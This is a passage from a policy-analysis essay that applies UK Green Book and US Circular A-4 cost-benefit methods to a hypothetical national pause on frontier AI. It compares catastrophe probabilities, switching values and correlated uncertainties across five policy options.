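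The method needs a realistic forecast of both paths. The Green Book calls the path without a new policy "business as usual" and stresses that people and organisations will still respond to events. Without a pause, DNA sellers might start checking their orders and software companies would keep fixing flaws, so a misuse hazard of 0.6% could be too high. The Green Book warns that overestimating the risks of business as usual makes government action look too attractive, and that underestimating them does the opposite.

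The American equivalent is Circular A-4, the budget office's instructions to federal agencies for analysing regulations. Cordes (2026), who reviewed a draft of its 2023 revision, describes the circular as a durable framework that has lasted through six administrations. In January 2025, little more than a year after the revision was issued, an executive order required the budget office to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 version, which is now in force.

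The 2003 version defines the baseline as the best assessment of how the world would look without the proposed action. It recommends trying more than one baseline when several are plausible and the choice makes a large difference. A pause by a single country would need more than one. Such a pause might hardly change the launch date of superintelligence or the tools available to attackers if developers abroad were about to launch their own, but it might change both if those developers were years behind.

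Official guidance does not guarantee that anyone will make the comparison. In *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (The Regulatory Review, 2025), Stuart Shapiro criticises an October 2025 memo from the office that reviews federal regulations, where he used to be an analyst. The memo cuts the review of deregulatory actions from 90 days to 28 and lists benefits that agencies need not quantify, such as "increases in the scope of private freedom". If an agency lifted a pause on AI under these rules, reviewers might have only four weeks to examine its estimate of the added risk.

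The Green Book also advises analysts to present each option in absolute terms instead of setting business as usual to zero. In the example, the paths differ by only 0.1 percentage points, but they could differ by that much even if both were nearly safe. The totals of 5.3% and 5.2% show that both are dangerous and that a better option would be worth finding. The guidance recommends a shortlist of about five options. The table adds three to the original two, including a programme of defences that starts at once and halves the misuse hazard from all AI.

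| Option | Hazards before launch, in points | Launch risk | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch in two years | 1.4 | 4.0% | 5.3% |
| Pause frontier AI for five years | 2.9 | 2.4% | 5.2% |
| Continue frontier development but postpone the launch for five years | 4.9 | 2.4% | 7.1% |
| Launch in two years, with better defences | 0.8 | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| Pause frontier AI for five years, with better defences | 1.8 | 2.4% | 4.1% |

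The pause alone removes about 0.1 points of risk and the defences alone about 0.6, but together they remove 1.2. The combination does better because the defences have more years to prevent attacks, which makes the longer wait less dangerous. There is no single correct way to divide the extra benefit between the two policies. The Green Book makes the same point about large programmes worth more than the sum of their parts.

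Totals also have to cover the same period. The example can stop at launch only because a successful launch ends every other hazard. If a successful launch instead left a permanent hazard of 0.2% a year, the early path would accumulate five more years of that hazard by year seven, bringing its total to 6.3%, compared with 5.2% for the pause. After that, both paths would face the same yearly hazard.

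### When the parts of the total are uncertain

A single total can hide how uncertain its parts are. Estimates of natural disaster risk rest on a long record, while launch risk is a judgement about a system nobody has built. Totals of 5.2% and 5.3% look equally precise, although most of the first could come from attacks using familiar chatbots and most of the second from a guess about superintelligence. A government might reasonably want to know what makes up each total before choosing.

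An analyst can list risks by category without using the categories to decide which risks to include. Shulman and Thornley list risks over the next century of 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from nuclear war. They then multiply the chances of avoiding each one, 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, to get about an 83% chance of avoiding all three, or at least a 17% risk of a global catastrophe. They take the figures from Ord, who counts a terrorist's AI-assisted plague as an engineered pandemic. Counting that risk under AI instead would change both categories' figures but not the overall risk.

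Separate lines also let the analyst find what the Green Book calls a switching value, the point at which a change in one assumption reverses the decision. In the example, launching in two years becomes the better choice if launch risk after the pause is above about 2.55% instead of the assumed 2.4%, or if the hazard from AI already released averages more than about 0.23% a year during the pause instead of the assumed 0.2%. Open-weight models have kept improving by several routes that a pause might not stop, so the hazard could easily rise that far, and the apparent advantage of the pause is too small to rely on.

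The analyst should give each uncertain input a range and try the same value on both paths. Suppose the hazard from AI already released could be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.6% a year. The total then runs from 5.1% to 6.1% without the pause and from 4.2% to 7.8% with it. The choice still matters even though these ranges overlap, because the true hazard is the same on both paths. At the low end the pause is better by 0.9 percentage points, and at the high end it is worse by 1.7.

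Launch risk and misuse may also be related. If AI companies are careless, poor security could help attackers steal their models, and the same carelessness could make a launch more dangerous. Both risks would then be high. But a secretive project could have low misuse and high launch risk if it keeps its models away from attackers and also from outside researchers who might have found dangerous faults.

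In the next table, launch risk without a pause is equally likely to be 1% or 7%, and the hazard from AI already released is equally likely to be 0.05% or 0.35% a year. The averages are still 4% and 0.2%, and the pause still removes two-fifths of the launch risk.

| How the risks are related | Launch risk without a pause | Yearly hazard from AI already released | Total if launch is in two years | Total with the pause |
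|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both low | 1% | 0.05% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| Both high | 7% | 0.35% | 8.6% | 7.9% |
| Only misuse high | 1% | 0.35% | 2.7% | 4.4% |
| Only launch risk high | 7% | 0.05% | 8.0% | 6.0% |

The average totals are about 5.3% without the pause and 5.2% with it, whether the two risks rise together or move in opposite directions. Shulman and Thornley likewise conclude that plausible correlations between catastrophes would not greatly reduce their total.

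The relationship between launch risk and misuse hazard matters much more for the size of the loss from a wrong choice. A high launch risk favors pausing, while a high misuse hazard from existing AI favors launching sooner. If both are high or both are low, these reasons partly cancel and the loss is less than one percentage point, compared with about two points if only one is high.

Research that revealed the true risks before the decision would lower the average probability of catastrophe, compared with always pausing, by about 0.2 percentage points if the risks rise together and by about 0.9 if they move in opposite directions. A model that treats the risks as independent would put the benefit at about 0.5 points, which is too high in the first case and too low in the second.
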